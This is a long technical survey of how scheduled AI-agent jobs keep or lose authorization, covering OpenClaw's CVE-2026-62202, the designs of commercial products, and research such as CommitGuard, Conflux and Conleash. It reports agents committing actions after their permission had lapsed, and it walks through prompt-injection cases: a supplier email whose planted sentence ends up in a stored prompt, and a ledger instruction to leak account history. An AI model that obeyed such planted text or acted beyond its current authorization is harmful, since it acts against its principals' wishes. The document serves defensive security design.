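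The description of CVE-2026-62202 says attackers could "execute or persist actions" beyond their authorization. That phrase may be a template rather than a specific warning about jobs that keep running, since INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62199* (2026) uses almost the same phrase for an unrelated fault in how OpenClaw filters environment variables.

OSV and INCIBE start the range of affected versions at 2026.6.1, while NixOS marks everything before 2026.6.9 as affected. The narrower range seems more likely to be right because it matches the advisory from VulnCheck, which assigned the CVE number. Someone running an older version should still update because of the other faults in the table.

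### What OpenClaw now stores with a job

Under the current design, every new job that can use tools carries an explicit tool policy. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, when an agent creates a job, OpenClaw limits the job to the tools available in the creating turn, and the agent can't widen the stored list. This limit matches the creation profile almost exactly and, as the rule requires, comes from the turn, not from the user's usual rights.

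A job's creator can request fewer tools with the `--tools` option, which limits the job to named tools, such as `exec` and `read`. This list is R in the formula S = R ∩ P. An older version of OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* documentation already included the option, but its entry didn't mention an automatic cap. Because the list contains only tool names, it doesn't catch the kind of widened arguments that Ameur and colleagues found.

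OpenClaw's *Manage automations* adds that when an administrator creates a job through chat, OpenClaw keeps the caller's account, session and "captured tool restrictions". If the capture is incomplete, the job can't inherit the missing tools. This is the safe choice, because otherwise a failure to record a restriction would grant access. However, some jobs will fail for a reason their creators can't easily see.

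A job that an authenticated operator creates without `--tools` gets the policy `*`, which means no restriction. OpenClaw departs from the rule here, since the rule would expand `*` into a list of tools at creation. This is fairly easy to defend because the operator already controls the Gateway, but an agent running an old prompt may still read a hostile message after gaining a new tool.

Jobs that run a fixed command don't involve a model. They run inside the Gateway process, where the agent's tool policy doesn't apply. OpenClaw therefore requires `operator.admin` to create one and directs people to the command line or the Gateway's API instead of the chat. Otherwise, a guest who couldn't use the shell might be able to run shell commands by asking for a command job.

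The documentation's example of a command job runs `scripts/check-queue.sh` every 15 minutes. The job stores only the script's path, so an agent that can write to the folder but isn't allowed to run commands could still run them by editing the script. The administrator therefore has to protect the file as well.

### What OpenClaw checks when the job runs

The clearest example of a live ceiling is in jobs run through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which OpenClaw can use. A job that Codex creates can store a list of the apps available to its creator and the limits on them. At each run, OpenClaw narrows this stored limit to what the current policy allows, so the run gets S ∩ L(t) in the rule's notation. OpenClaw also requires the same Codex profile and account. If the owner has revoked an app, or if the app needs approval, the run stops with an error and never switches to other or broader credentials.

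OpenClaw's *Automations* describes a similar check for a setting called Access, which selects the cybersecurity access programme a job uses. Saving the setting doesn't grant that access, because the role, account, model and runtime must still permit it when the job runs. OpenClaw also stores these jobs in a form that older versions don't recognize, so if someone installs an older version, it sets the jobs aside instead of running them with a different level of access. The same precaution would suit tool restrictions in general, because a version that doesn't read a stored limit can't enforce it.

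For ordinary tools, OpenClaw describes the stored list as a restriction on the job, so the agent's current policy presumably still applies. In a related case, the turn that resumes the original work after a group of sub-agents finishes can use a saved copy of the requester's policy. OpenClaw explicitly says that current restrictions and revocations still apply to that turn and that the handoff adds no tools. The requester's usual tools remain visible to the model, but OpenClaw refuses any call that the saved policy denies.

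Scheduled jobs may also need approval for a particular command. OpenClaw treats the user as absent during isolated runs, but it can send an approval request to a connected device or app and hold the run until somebody answers. If the person chooses "Always allow", OpenClaw creates a grant limited in scope, and later runs of the job proceed without another request. This grant is a form of re-authorization, which the owner can list or revoke. "Always allow" is convenient for a job that runs every 15 minutes, though a tired owner may approve more than they intended.

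### Editing and running another person's job

An owner or a Control UI administrator can ask the agent to inspect, change, run or delete any job on the Gateway, whoever created it. In an earlier version of the documentation, only Control UI administrators could do this, and OpenClaw explicitly excluded requests from chat channels. In the newer version, chat users can do it only if the owner list names them. A matching display name or a wildcard in the list isn't enough.

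OpenClaw gives the agent a separate single-use grant for each operation, which expires after 60 seconds and belongs to one active run. For chat owners, the Gateway checks the owner list when the agent uses the grant and again just before saving the change, so someone who loses owner status in the meantime can't complete the edit. The Gateway also logs each administrator's request and whether it succeeded.

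A job edited this way by an administrator keeps its original creator and the policy it runs under. An owner who corrects a guest's job therefore adds no tools to it, which is also the result under the rule.

If the editor has fewer tools than the job, the rule would remove the tools that the editor lacks, while OpenClaw keeps the existing policy. Owners and administrators normally have broad rights, so this difference will rarely matter for their edits. It matters more when a session edits a job that it created earlier, because the session may have lost a tool since then, such as the shell. If the session can still rewrite the prompt and the job keeps the shell, the session can use the shell through the job but not directly. An implementation should check this case specifically.

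When a timer starts a job, the run doesn't inherit the request state of the conversation that created or last edited the job, but a run started by a person keeps that person's authority. The job's stored policy should still limit the tools in a manual run, because the right to manage a job doesn't replace that policy. Harness's stricter rule would also remove any tool the caller lacks.

A running job has little power over the scheduler. With the relevant grant, an isolated run can read the scheduler's status and its own history, and it can delete its own job. It can't use that grant to see or delete other jobs. OpenClaw gives scheduled jobs instructions for deleting themselves but doesn't give them to runs that an external webhook starts, so a stranger's message doesn't arrive with those instructions.

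OpenClaw can also suggest an automation after a user has made the same request several times. The agent restates the task and the schedule in ordinary language, and creates the job only if the user agrees. It then runs the job once as a test and removes it if the test fails. This is a good time to discover a missing tool, because the user is still there to change the request. The documentation's sample confirmation lists the time, the task and where the result will appear, but not the tools. Adding them would let the user see which tools they are approving.

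### Jobs created before the cap

An old OpenClaw job with no explicit tool policy keeps its existing behaviour until someone edits its tool policy or recreates the job. This keeps these jobs working but leaves the old weakness in place.

The project is stricter about provenance. The repair command `openclaw doctor --fix` can add a missing creator account to an old job, but only if the stored identity proves whose job it was. The command doesn't infer the creator from the chat where the job delivers its results. If the identity is unclear, an administrator has to resolve it.

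Once the command has restored the account, the session that created the job can change the job's prompt without supplying a tool cap, and the job keeps its old execution policy. New instructions can therefore run under permissions that nobody has reviewed. The rule would close this gap when the prompt is edited, by limiting the job to permissions that it already had and that the editing session has now.

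Updating the software might not have limited a job that a guest stored while the Gateway was vulnerable to CVE-2026-62202. That depends on whether the repair in 2026.6.9 covered existing jobs or only new ones. An administrator who gave other people access during that period should inspect the stored jobs as well as install the update. Setting an explicit tool policy on a job, or recreating it, ends its exemption.

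### Separate Gateways for people who don't trust each other

OpenClaw's developers don't present a shared Gateway as a strong barrier between users. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-7437-7hg8-frrw* (2026) reproduces an advisory that describes the software as a local assistant under its user's control and doesn't assume that it keeps multiple customers separate. OpenClaw's *Release notes* tell users who don't trust each other to run separate Gateways. They also warn that default settings on a shared Gateway may let one agent read another's conversations, including those of other users.

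CVE-2026-62202 seems to be a fault in a protection that OpenClaw had at least implicitly promised. OpenClaw lets an owner deny tools to particular senders, and an owner who uses the feature will reasonably expect it to cover scheduled jobs. The project also accepted the fault as a vulnerability and fixed it.

Separate Gateways are still safer where a guest might be hostile. In the office, the group chat could have its own Gateway with access to the calendar and the chat, but no email account or shell on a computer that matters. A job that lost its restrictions there still couldn't reach the owner's email or an important computer. However, the owner would have to maintain a second installation and could no longer use one assistant, with one memory, in both places. For colleagues who trust each other and mainly want to avoid accidents, a shared Gateway with stored tool caps is probably enough.

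## Scheduled agents in commercial products: whose rights the run uses

OpenClaw limits a scheduled job by storing a tool policy with it. Most commercial products start by setting whose login the run uses, which determines much of what the job can do.

Five products differ in whose rights a scheduled run uses. Claude Code has cloud scheduled tasks, which Anthropic used to call routines and still labels a research preview. Each task is a saved prompt with code repositories and connectors (links to services such as Slack). OpenAI's *Automations*, as of May 2026, describes a similar feature in Codex that runs in an app on the user's computer. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, also from May, covers Copilot Studio, a product for building agents that can start when, for example, someone adds a file to a shared folder. Glean sells agents to companies and explains its schedules in *Security Best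 Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents*. Docker's agent has a "restricted" mode for unattended runs, but Docker's *Permissions* describes no scheduler, so something like cron would have to start it.

"Not stated" in the table means that the companies' documents cited in this section don't settle the point.

| Product | Whose rights the run uses | Where its tools come from | A prompt with nobody present | Who can edit the job | If the creator leaves |
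|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud tasks | The creator's, through linked accounts | Connectors listed in the task; network access looked up at each run | A classifier decides most cases; otherwise the run waits | The creator | Not stated |
| Codex automations | The user's local account, within a sandbox | The user's default sandbox settings; no stored copy mentioned | Codex doesn't ask, where policy allows; calls outside the sandbox fail | The user, Codex on request, or a skill | Not stated |
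| Copilot Studio event triggers | The maker's | Actions the maker has defined | A missing login stops the run | The maker and coauthors | An administrator can name a new owner; what happens to the old logins is not stated |
| Glean scheduled agents | Those of the person running the agent | The builder's configuration and the administrator's list of write tools | Other write tools need confirmation or can't run | Builders with permission | Not stated for personal schedules |
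| Docker's agent, "restricted" | Presumably the local account that starts it | A stored safety mode, with rules read at startup | The agent refuses without asking | Not stated | Not stated |

### What stays fixed after creation

None of the five companies documents a rule that a scheduled job may hold no more tools than the session that created it.

Anthropic comes fairly close to keeping scheduled runs within the privileges they were authorized with. Each Claude Code task has its own list of connectors, and a service the user connects later is presumably left off until the user adds it. However, the list starts with every connector on the account, so a user who accepts the defaults grants more than most tasks need. The network limits are part of a shared cloud environment, and changes to that environment apply from the next run. A task with one repository can also load a tool server from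 a configuration file in that repository. Since each run downloads the repository again, someone who can change that file could probably add tools to the task.

Anthropic's `/schedule` command, which creates tasks from a conversation, doesn't work inside a cloud session, so a scheduled run can't use it to schedule another run.

For Codex, OpenAI mentions only the user's default sandbox settings. If a user changes the default from read-only to full access, every stored automation would apparently gain full access. An automation could also have more rights than the session that created it, because users can request automations in an ordinary conversation, and that conversation might be read-only while the default is full access. Both are untested inferences from OpenAI's description. The problem is also less serious than the OpenClaw fault, since the conversation and the automation belong to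 the same person. It would matter most if hostile text in the conversation had led the agent to create the automation.

Docker's agent keeps its safety mode when a user resumes a session, unless the user explicitly chooses another. At startup, however, it combines the user's permission rules with those in the agent's own configuration file. A deny rule from either source blocks a call, but if no deny rule matches, an allow rule from either source is enough to approve it. Adding an allow rule to the agent's file can therefore give the next run more rights, whereas the rule for automations would require both sources to allow the call.

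### Permission prompts in unattended runs

When nobody is there to answer an approval prompt, the five products variously refuse the call, pause the run or treat the lack of an answer as consent. Anthropic also adds a model that decides in the person's place.

In "restricted" mode, Docker's agent classifies each call as safe (such as listing a folder), destructive (such as deleting one by force) or unknown. It runs safe calls and refuses all others without asking, with two exceptions. An allow rule can approve even a destructive call, so a downloaded configuration file needs checking before use. An "ask" rule set for the session still produces a prompt, and nobody may be there to answer it.

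Codex automations use an approval policy called "never" where the organization permits it. Under this policy, calls that would change a file or use the network fail in a read-only sandbox, but with full access Codex can make them without asking. If administrators forbid the policy, automations follow the approval behaviour of the user's chosen mode. OpenAI doesn't say what happens then if nobody answers an approval prompt.

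Claude Code normally starts a cloud run in auto mode, where a classifier model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need approval. The run still stops and waits if an action matches an ask rule, or if the classifier has blocked too many actions. Waiting is safe, but it can delay a scheduled job for hours until its owner checks on it. The owner can also miss a blocked action, because the run history shows only how the session ended. A run that couldn't reach a website may count as a success, and the owner would learn of the problem only by reading the transcript.

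In Glean, administrators decide in advance which write tools can run without confirmation. Glean also advises builders to fix each tool's destination, for example to one Slack channel, and to avoid destinations such as every address in an email thread. In Copilot Studio, an agent that lacks a login for an action asks the user for one and can't continue the session without it.

Refusal seems the best default for unattended work, but it can lead people to grant too many permissions. *Scheduled Agents Are Unattended Agents* (Levi, 2026), a security vendor's blog post, describes an owner who adds a permission after a job fails at two in the morning. Such permissions accumulate until the failures stop, and nobody removes them. OpenClaw avoids these failures by running local Codex sessions without approval prompts or a sandbox by default.

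A test run is a better way to grant permissions because the owner is present and can see what the job is trying to do. For Claude's local tasks, the third-party guide *Claude Scheduled Tasks* recommends pressing "Run now" after creating the task and choosing "always allow" at each prompt. But if the job has little to do during the test, it may not make a call that it needs later. An "always allow" permission can also remain after the reason for it is gone.

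### A person's credentials

Running a job with its creator's credentials has several advantages. Nobody has to set up another account, and the job can't reach anything in a linked service that its creator can't. If the company removes the creator's access to a service, the job normally loses it too. For example, when a Claude Code user's GitHub connection expires, their scheduled task skips its runs, and it turns off after 72 hours without a connection. There is also a named person to ask about the job.

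Typically, the failure is that other people can use the creator's rights. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* says makers see a warning about this before they publish an agent, because people without their own authorization may reach data through it. Coauthors are another risk because, according to Microsoft's *Share agents with other users*, they can edit, configure and publish an agent, though they can't delete it. If a coauthor rewrites the instructions and the maker's logins stay in place, the coauthor can control how the agent uses the maker's access, much as Colin could if he were allowed to edit Dana's SECURITY DEFINER function in PostgreSQL.

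Anthropic avoids much of this by keeping each task in one person's account and not sharing it with teammates. But the task still has all the creator's exemptions, so a GitHub branch protection rule that the creator can bypass doesn't stop the scheduled run either. Everything the run does also appears under the creator's name, including commits and Slack messages the creator may never have read.

Glean gives an agent the rights of the person running it, whoever built it. A colleague who runs the agent therefore doesn't gain the builder's access. The risk instead falls on the person running the agent, because the builder can publish a new version that acts with that person's rights, just as Colin's ordinary function ran with Dana's.

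Glean partly deals with this by deactivating people's schedules after certain changes to the agent. Each person then has to switch their schedule back on, which is a kind of re-authorization. Minor edits, such as a new default value for an input field, leave the schedules running. But if that field holds the address for a weekly report, the edit could redirect the report unless Glean has stored the old address with the schedule. By default, Glean lets ordinary members publish updates to shared agents, but it recommends that only moderators publish updates to scheduled ones.

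Microsoft has announced a similar change: triggers that use the end user's credentials. According to a notice reposted by itelio, a preview was scheduled for 30 July 2026, and triggers built the older way, through Power Automate, would keep working. Microsoft's *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026) puts general release in January 2027. According to another reposted notice, administrators could block makers' credentials altogether from 25 August, with the block off by default.

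Any job that depends on its creator's login has a problem when the creator leaves. Microsoft calls an agent without an owner "orphaned" and tells administrators how to assign a new owner. The old owner then loses access to the agent, but the instructions don't cover whether the agent's connections continue to use the old owner's login.

### An account that belongs to the agent

The alternative is to give the agent an account of its own. Glean's *Agent identity*, which announced this feature as a public beta, argues for it with the example of an agent that sorts support tickets. If the agent uses the identity of whoever runs it, it works only for colleagues who already have access to every system involved. When a senior person runs it, it gets far more access than it needs. The records then attribute all the agent's work to that person, who may not have read any of it.

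With its own account, the agent can be limited to the few rights that ticket sorting requires. It also doesn't depend on one employee's login, so, according to Glean, it keeps running through holidays, role changes and password resets. The audit log attributes each action to the agent and records the user or schedule that started it. For a job that belongs to a team, this seems better than using the login of whichever member created it.

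The weakness is the same as in the office example, where the guest and the owner share the assistant's account. If an agent can update every project's tickets, a person with access to only one project may be able to change tickets in the others by asking the agent. The account needs enough access for every task anyone gives the agent, so its rights are likely to grow as more teams use the agent.

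Glean's agents with their own accounts use tools that an administrator has approved, and roles limit who can create, edit and run these agents. These controls limit who can misuse the account, but they don't automatically restrict each job to its creator's rights. GitHub's safe outputs go further, because the agent can only request a change and a separate job makes it.

A company could also create one account for each important job. Levi recommends this because most platforms don't yet offer credentials for individual scheduled jobs. These accounts resemble the rule-specific tokens designed for IFTTT, except that somebody has to create and remove each account by hand.

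### The ambient authority of a local account

Some scheduled agents run on the user's computer with the ambient authority of a local account. A Codex automation works on a project stored there, local tasks in Claude's desktop app have direct access to the user's files and tools, and anyone can use cron to start an agent from the command line.

Running scheduled jobs on the user's own computer is convenient, and for some work it is the only practical option. A job that tidies a folder or tests unfinished code needs the files on that computer. The user doesn't have to copy them to a cloud service or store a password there, and the job can't run while the computer is off. The operating system can also enforce limits that the model can't override. For example, Codex's command-line version by default has no network access and can write only to the current project's workspace.

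Without such a sandbox, the run can reach almost everything the user can, including saved passwords and the keys to other computers. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems and finds that the agents have most of the functions but few of the protections. Of the 116 operating-system mechanisms it lists, 65 were missing from agents. In tests of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, each tool had its own access checks, so an agent could use the shell to write a file that its file tool had blocked. Removing the file tool from a scheduled job would therefore achieve little if the job kept an unrestricted shell.

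The job's instructions may also be exposed. According to the third-party guide claudefa.st, Claude's local tasks keep their prompts in ordinary files, and an edit takes effect at the next run. Storing only a script's path has the same weakness. Docker describes its permission rules as protection against accidents and recommends a sandbox for agents the user doesn't trust.

### When a stored prompt loses its origin

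The host can't tell who wrote a run's instructions from the account the run uses. Suppose the owner asks the office assistant to read a supplier's email and schedule a weekly reminder about the delivery. The email also contains a sentence asking the reader to send a copy of the week's meetings to an outside address. If the assistant copies that sentence into the job's prompt and the host stores only the text, the sentence will appear in next Monday's run as part of the owner's request, as the guest's sentence could in the morning job.

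*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that scheduled tasks can bring outside text back as a user's message, which the model may then obey as the user's own request. An automatic permission check that looks for consent in the user's messages can make the same mistake. Keeping a fuller record isn't enough if the host doesn't verify it, since all three agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as a user's message.

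Anthropic has addressed part of the problem. When a Claude Code task starts, the model treats the saved prompt as its assignment, but not as live input from the user or as consent for an action during the run. A sentence such as "the owner has approved this" should therefore not count as approval. The host also marks text that arrives with an API call as untrusted, and the model isn't supposed to follow it unless the saved prompt includes an instruction to do so. This protects the user if somebody steals the token that starts the task.

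The saved prompt's origin is less well recorded. According to Anthropic, the trigger shows only that an authorized session on the user's account stored the prompt earlier. The session in the office example was authorized, yet it copied a sentence from the supplier's email into the prompt. To preserve that sentence's origin, the host would have to record which passages came from the email and mark them at every run. This is difficult when the model has summarized several sources in its own words.

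As with the guest's morning job, a fixed tool profile limits the damage even if the model is wrong about who wrote the text. But the reminder job needs email, so the run could still send the meetings to the outside address. The host can prevent that by allowing email only to the owner. The model will still mistake the supplier's sentence for the owner's request, though, and the same sentence could mislead it in any later job with a wider profile.

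## Permission that lapses before the automation runs

A scheduled job can keep the tools it started with and still do something nobody permits any longer. Suppose the office owner approves a customer's refund on Monday and asks the assistant to pay it on Wednesday. On Tuesday a colleague finds that the firm has already refunded the customer, and withdraws the approval. If the assistant pays anyway, the payment is unauthorized, even though capability monotonicity holds because the assistant has gained no privileges since Monday.

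Programmers call this kind of mistake time-of-check to time-of-use. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old result. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* applies the term to delegated authority and treats the gap between granting and using a permission as a structural problem.

The live ceiling catches some of these cases. If the owner takes the payment tool away on Tuesday, Wednesday's run can't use it. The ceiling doesn't help in the refund example, though, because the assistant still has the payment tool and has lost only the approval for one payment.

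### Four conditions for acting on an earlier approval

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested what agents do when their permission lapses between the moment they read it and the commit, the moment their action takes lasting effect. Whatever permits the action is called a witness. It might be an approval, a lease or a particular version of a web page. A witness still authorizes the action only if it meets four conditions at the commit:

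- It is fresh, meaning that it hasn't expired and nobody has revoked or replaced it.
- It is causally prior, meaning that the steps the action depends on have finished in the right order. A refund that depends on a fraud check has to wait for the result.
- It is bound to the same effect, so approval of one customer's refund doesn't cover another's.
- It is eligible at commit, meaning that the line of work behind the action is still live. If the owner has dropped a plan, a refund left over from it shouldn't go out.

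Before acting, an agent may turn the approval into a plan, a saved address or a message to another agent. The conditions therefore apply to every witness the action depends on, however many steps back.

### How the study withdrew permission

Santos-Grueiro prepared 54 tasks, 18 each for browsers, tools and multi-agent work. In the browser tasks, an agent changed account settings, bought things, booked appointments or handled documents. In one, the page redrew itself before the agent's final click to change a payment setting, so the agent acted on an outdated page. The tool tasks involved tickets, software releases, databases and passwords. In one of these, the approval for a ticket expired before the agent wrote to it. In the multi-agent tasks, one agent relied on the work of others, and a typical failure was that the result of a cancelled branch of work still reached a shared record or a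 live system.

Each task ran once undisturbed and four times with a change that removed the permission, for a total of 270 runs, 216 of them disturbed. The changes included expired permissions, newer versions of an approval, replies that arrived in the wrong order and outdated views of shared data. The agent's goal stayed the same. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in the agent framework LangGraph. Nothing rechecked the permission before the commit.

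| Tasks | Runs | Reached the visible result | Authorized completions | Unauthorized commits | Stopped safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 90 | 89 | 19 | 70 | 1 |
| Tool | 90 | 83 | 18 | 65 | 7 |
| Multi-agent | 90 | 90 | 18 | 72 | 0 |
| All | 270 | 262 | 55 | 207 | 8 |

All 54 undisturbed runs were authorized. Of the 216 disturbed runs, 207 committed without authorization, eight stopped safely and one finished with its authorization intact. Of the 207 failures, 105 began with lost freshness, 51 with a broken order of steps, 33 with lost eligibility and 18 with a wrong target.

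The 207 failures amount to 96% of the disturbed runs, but this doesn't estimate how often agents fail this way in ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro deliberately withdrew the permission in a sandbox and describes the work as a stress test. Because the system never rechecked permission, a high number was close to inevitable. The more useful finding is that 262 of the 270 runs looked successful, so someone who checked only whether the ticket had changed or the confirmation had appeared would have missed almost every failure. The disturbances alone don't seem to explain the failures, because 36 further runs with harmless delays and redrawn pages all stayed authorized.

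A revised version of the paper tests five models, with the authorization rule written into the prompt. When the models received timely notice of a change, GPT, Fable and Sonnet avoided nearly all unauthorized effects, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead with the unauthorized action, even where they could have discovered the change by rereading the record. A scheduled job is likely to run without notice, because its text was written before the permission was withdrawn and nobody is there to mention the change.

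The revised version also collects 17 security advisories from three deployed agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, an approval didn't cover what the agent did, although nothing had changed in between. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed. So the problem occurs in real use, though 17 advisories can't show how often.

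### Refusing at the last moment

Santos-Grueiro compared five remedies in three small tests. Telling the model to watch for outdated information still left unauthorized commits in all three. A recheck just before the action caught redrawn web pages but missed approvals that lapsed after the recheck. Tying the action to a version number caught those lapsed approvals but missed the redrawn pages. Making a new plan after a change and putting a final gate in front of the commit both worked in all three tests, usually by abandoning the action.

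CommitGuard, the proposed remedy, is a gate of this kind. Before a protected action, it gathers current evidence and tests the four conditions. If one fails, it aborts the action or, in its repair mode, first tries to obtain a valid permission. It also blocks the action when evidence is missing. The last check and the action have to happen as one indivisible step, because otherwise somebody could withdraw the approval between the two. For example, the payment service might accept a refund only if the approval is still at version 7.

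In a trial on 18 tasks, 17 of the 18 disturbed runs committed without authorization when CommitGuard only monitored them. When it enforced its decisions, no disturbed runs did, and all 18 undisturbed runs still finished. In a smaller comparison that tested repair, all six disturbed runs obtained a fresh permission in time and completed properly.

The gate can also block a lot of legitimate work. In a check with a closed model, it stopped all nine unauthorized commits but let through only one of 12 legitimate runs. When Santos-Grueiro withheld any one of the required signals, the gate refused all 36 decisions, half of which should have gone ahead. Before putting such a gate in front of its scheduled jobs, a firm would have to make sure its services report the evidence reliably. The gate can't detect forged evidence or control actions that bypass it.

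The revised paper describes a successor, CommitGate, which accepts an action if at least one complete justification is current. If two managers have each approved a refund and one withdraws approval, the other's approval is enough, but the gate won't combine parts of two lapsed justifications into a new one. Whether the gate blocks valid actions also depends on which changes it treats as relevant. In one test, nine authorized actions were each accompanied by a harmless change. The gate allowed all nine when it checked only facts relevant to the action, but blocked all nine when it used a single counter for the whole service, because it treated every unrelated change as a withdrawal.

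The same choice arises when a scheduler stores a policy version number with each job, as PACE's design would allow. Almost any firm will change some part of its policy over six months, and if one number covers the whole policy, each change would put every job on hold. Recording the versions of only the few tools and approvals that a job depends on takes more work but should cause far fewer needless stops.

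One of the revised paper's tests, which resembles a stored automation, used Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically. An older version of a Jenkins component allowed a rebuild after the approval had lapsed, but a later version blocks it.

### Snapshots, live checks and the people behind an action

Unlike a refund, which has a specific approval that somebody can withdraw, many scheduled jobs depend only on their creator's general permissions. The host then has to decide whether to check the permissions the creator had when the job was stored, those the creator has when it runs, or both.

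*Conflux* checks the current rights of everyone who influenced an action. In its main example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report by Ben. Ava chose the action and Ben supplied the value, so the agent may update the record only if both of them are allowed to. Just before the action, the host looks up each person's rights in the organization's existing access-control system. It also checks that a certificate it issued earlier still matches the action, the people involved and the current policy. If the policy changes between this check and the action, the action fails.

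Suppose Ava turned this into a weekly job in March, when she and Ben could both update records but neither could delete them. In one case, Ava moves to another team in June and loses the right to update records. In another, she is promoted in June and gains the right to delete them, and Ben's next report includes a request for the agent to delete a duplicate.

| What the host checks | Ava can no longer update records | Ava can now delete records |
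|---|---|---|
| Her rights in March (a stored snapshot) | The update goes through | The host refuses the deletion |
| Her rights now (a live check) | The host refuses the update | The deletion goes through |
| Both (the intersection) | The host refuses the update | The host refuses the deletion |
| Conflux: the current rights of Ava and Ben | The host refuses the update | The host refuses, unless Ben may delete records too |

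As with the office job, the intersection avoids the errors of both simpler checks, but it also refuses a deletion that Ava could now make by hand. Conflux stops this deletion because of Ben, and would allow it if he were promoted too. In the office, Conflux also wouldn't stop a guest's old job from gaining a tool that guests received after the job was created. A host could apply both the creation profile and Conflux's check, since each only removes rights.

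The designs differ again if Ava loses the right to update records in June and gets it back in September. Under the intersection, her job resumes, as the office job did when the owner restored the calendar. If the host had tied the job to a particular version of Ava's permission, the September permission would be a new version, and somebody would have to approve the job again. Requiring new approval after three months seems sensible for a job that changes customer records, but it would be a nuisance for one that posts the day's meetings.

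Conflux's rule may be too strict for long-running jobs. If Ben leaves the firm and loses his rights, the rule would apparently stop any job that still relies on his old reports to change a record. An agent can reduce the damage by completing the actions that don't need Ben's report before reading it, so that the report can't influence them. This doesn't help when one action needs information from both people.

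The paper proves that an action can't exceed the rights of anyone who influenced it, on five assumptions:

1. Every relevant action passes through the check.
2. The records identify everyone who influenced the action, and copying a text doesn't remove its original author.
3. The software applies the rule correctly.
4. The final check and the action form one step, or the action fails if the policy changes in between.
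5. The set of people involved is known and isn't empty.

Under the fifth assumption, a scheduled job can run only if its creator is recorded. Otherwise, Conflux has nobody whose rights it can check when the timer starts the job, so it has to refuse.

The proof covers the rule, but there is little evidence yet about how a working version performs. The paper reports runs on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers plant instructions for agents, but these runs only read data, so they can't show whether Conflux blocks harmful actions. The proof also doesn't cover messages, such as the office guest's emails, which depend on separate checks of visibility and consent. Conflux's specification lets one person lend a right to another, but the running system currently refuses this.

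### "Always allow" without a boundary

People often create long-lasting permissions without realizing it, by choosing "always allow" when an agent asks to use a tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants help with a product enquiry. The agent asks to search the user's files for a price, and the user, tired of prompts, always allows the search tool. Later in the task, the agent searches the user's whole home folder, and the host allows the call because the tool is the same. If the user has also approved the email tool, the agent can send away what it found. Some hosts limit such a permission to one project, but according to the paper, this controls only when the tool may run without asking, not where it may search.

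The paper's system, Conleash, sits between the host and the tools and applies the user's consent within a set boundary. For each call, it identifies where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. When the agent first asks to search for prices, the user can allow searches in one file or in the sales folder. Later searches inside the chosen boundary run without a prompt, while a search of the home folder triggers a new one. Each answer becomes a rule, so Conleash should ask fewer questions over time.

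Users can also state absolute limits in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. Conleash turns these into rules that no later "always allow" can override. It tracks sensitive data through intermediate steps, so compressing a file before emailing it doesn't bypass the limit.

Li and colleagues tested Conleash on 984 recorded sequences of tool calls from 13 real MCP servers. It let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt, caught 99.4% of the calls that went beyond what the user had allowed, and added about 8 milliseconds per step. On 50 real agent sessions it did slightly worse, catching 278 of 291 boundary crossings (95.5%). The 13 it missed would matter more in an unattended run, where nobody is watching for other signs of trouble. Li and colleagues also assumed that the servers weren't malicious.

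In a study with 16 users, 15 preferred Conleash to the ordinary prompts and one had no preference. Participants chose "always allow" with a boundary 3.5 times as often as they chose the unlimited version under the ordinary system. The paper presents this as a success, and it mostly is, because people can set a narrow rule instead of answering the same prompt repeatedly. But users could also end up with more standing permissions than before.

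None of the four parts of a boundary is a date, so under the design the paper describes, a rule that a user creates for a March sales campaign would still apply in September. Adding an end date or a particular job to the boundary looks straightforward. Conleash also relies on asking the user when a call crosses the boundary, which isn't possible in an unattended run.

### Credentials for minutes, jobs for months

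The safest credential for an agent would expire as soon as its task is finished, which seems to rule out a job meant to run every night for a year. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by Cloudflare, resolves this by treating each night's run as a new task. Somebody approves a template for the job once, and the template lasts for months but grants no access by itself. At the start of each run, the host limits the template to what the responsible person and the agent service are currently allowed to do, applies the data owner's policies, and issues a credential for the permissions that remain.

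In Silverlock's example, a finance team's agent compares a payment company's report with two of the firm's ledgers every night. Its permission lasts ten minutes and covers the report, the two ledgers, a support request to the payment company and a short summary for the finance team. Once the agent has fetched the report, which the firm classes as protected, the host removes its access to the payment company until the next authorized task. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support request. When the agent tries to obey, the host refuses the request, even though the run began with permission to make one.

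If a run needs a new credential before it finishes, the host checks the original limits again. Renewing the credential can't restore a permission the host has removed or extend the run past its maximum length.

Short-lived credentials also limit how long a withdrawn permission stays usable. In one test by Santos-Grueiro, a service issued a grant at time 10 that expired at time 12. The underlying permission ended at time 11, but the service accepted the grant until time 12 and refused it at 13. This delay is at most about ten minutes with a ten-minute credential, but could be months with a token that lasts that long. Ten minutes is probably fine for reading a ledger but may be too long for a refund, so a payment also needs the check at the commit.

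Silverlock's design still relies on some long-lived access. In the example, a broker exchanges the agent service's broad identity for a narrow credential each night, so an attacker who controlled the broker could presumably obtain much more than one run's permissions. The design is a reference architecture published without measurements, and it assumes that each task acts under a single authority settled before the task starts. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build a complete system for an agent that serves several people with different rights, which is the situation Conflux addresses.

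### Renewal, expiry and review

Daily credentials don't determine how long the job itself should last. A template that somebody approved in March may still produce a valid credential every night a year later, when nobody reads the results.

Automatic renewal that rechecks current rights keeps a job running only while its creator still has the necessary access. This suits routine work. Services favor automatic renewal because users are hard to reach, as IFTTT's refresh tokens show. But the recheck can't detect that a job is no longer needed, because the creator's rights may be unchanged.

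A job with a fixed expiry date stops unless somebody renews it, so forgotten jobs end without anyone having to find them. But useful jobs can stop too, perhaps while their owner is on holiday. An expiry date works best for jobs tied to something that will end, such as a sales campaign or an audit.

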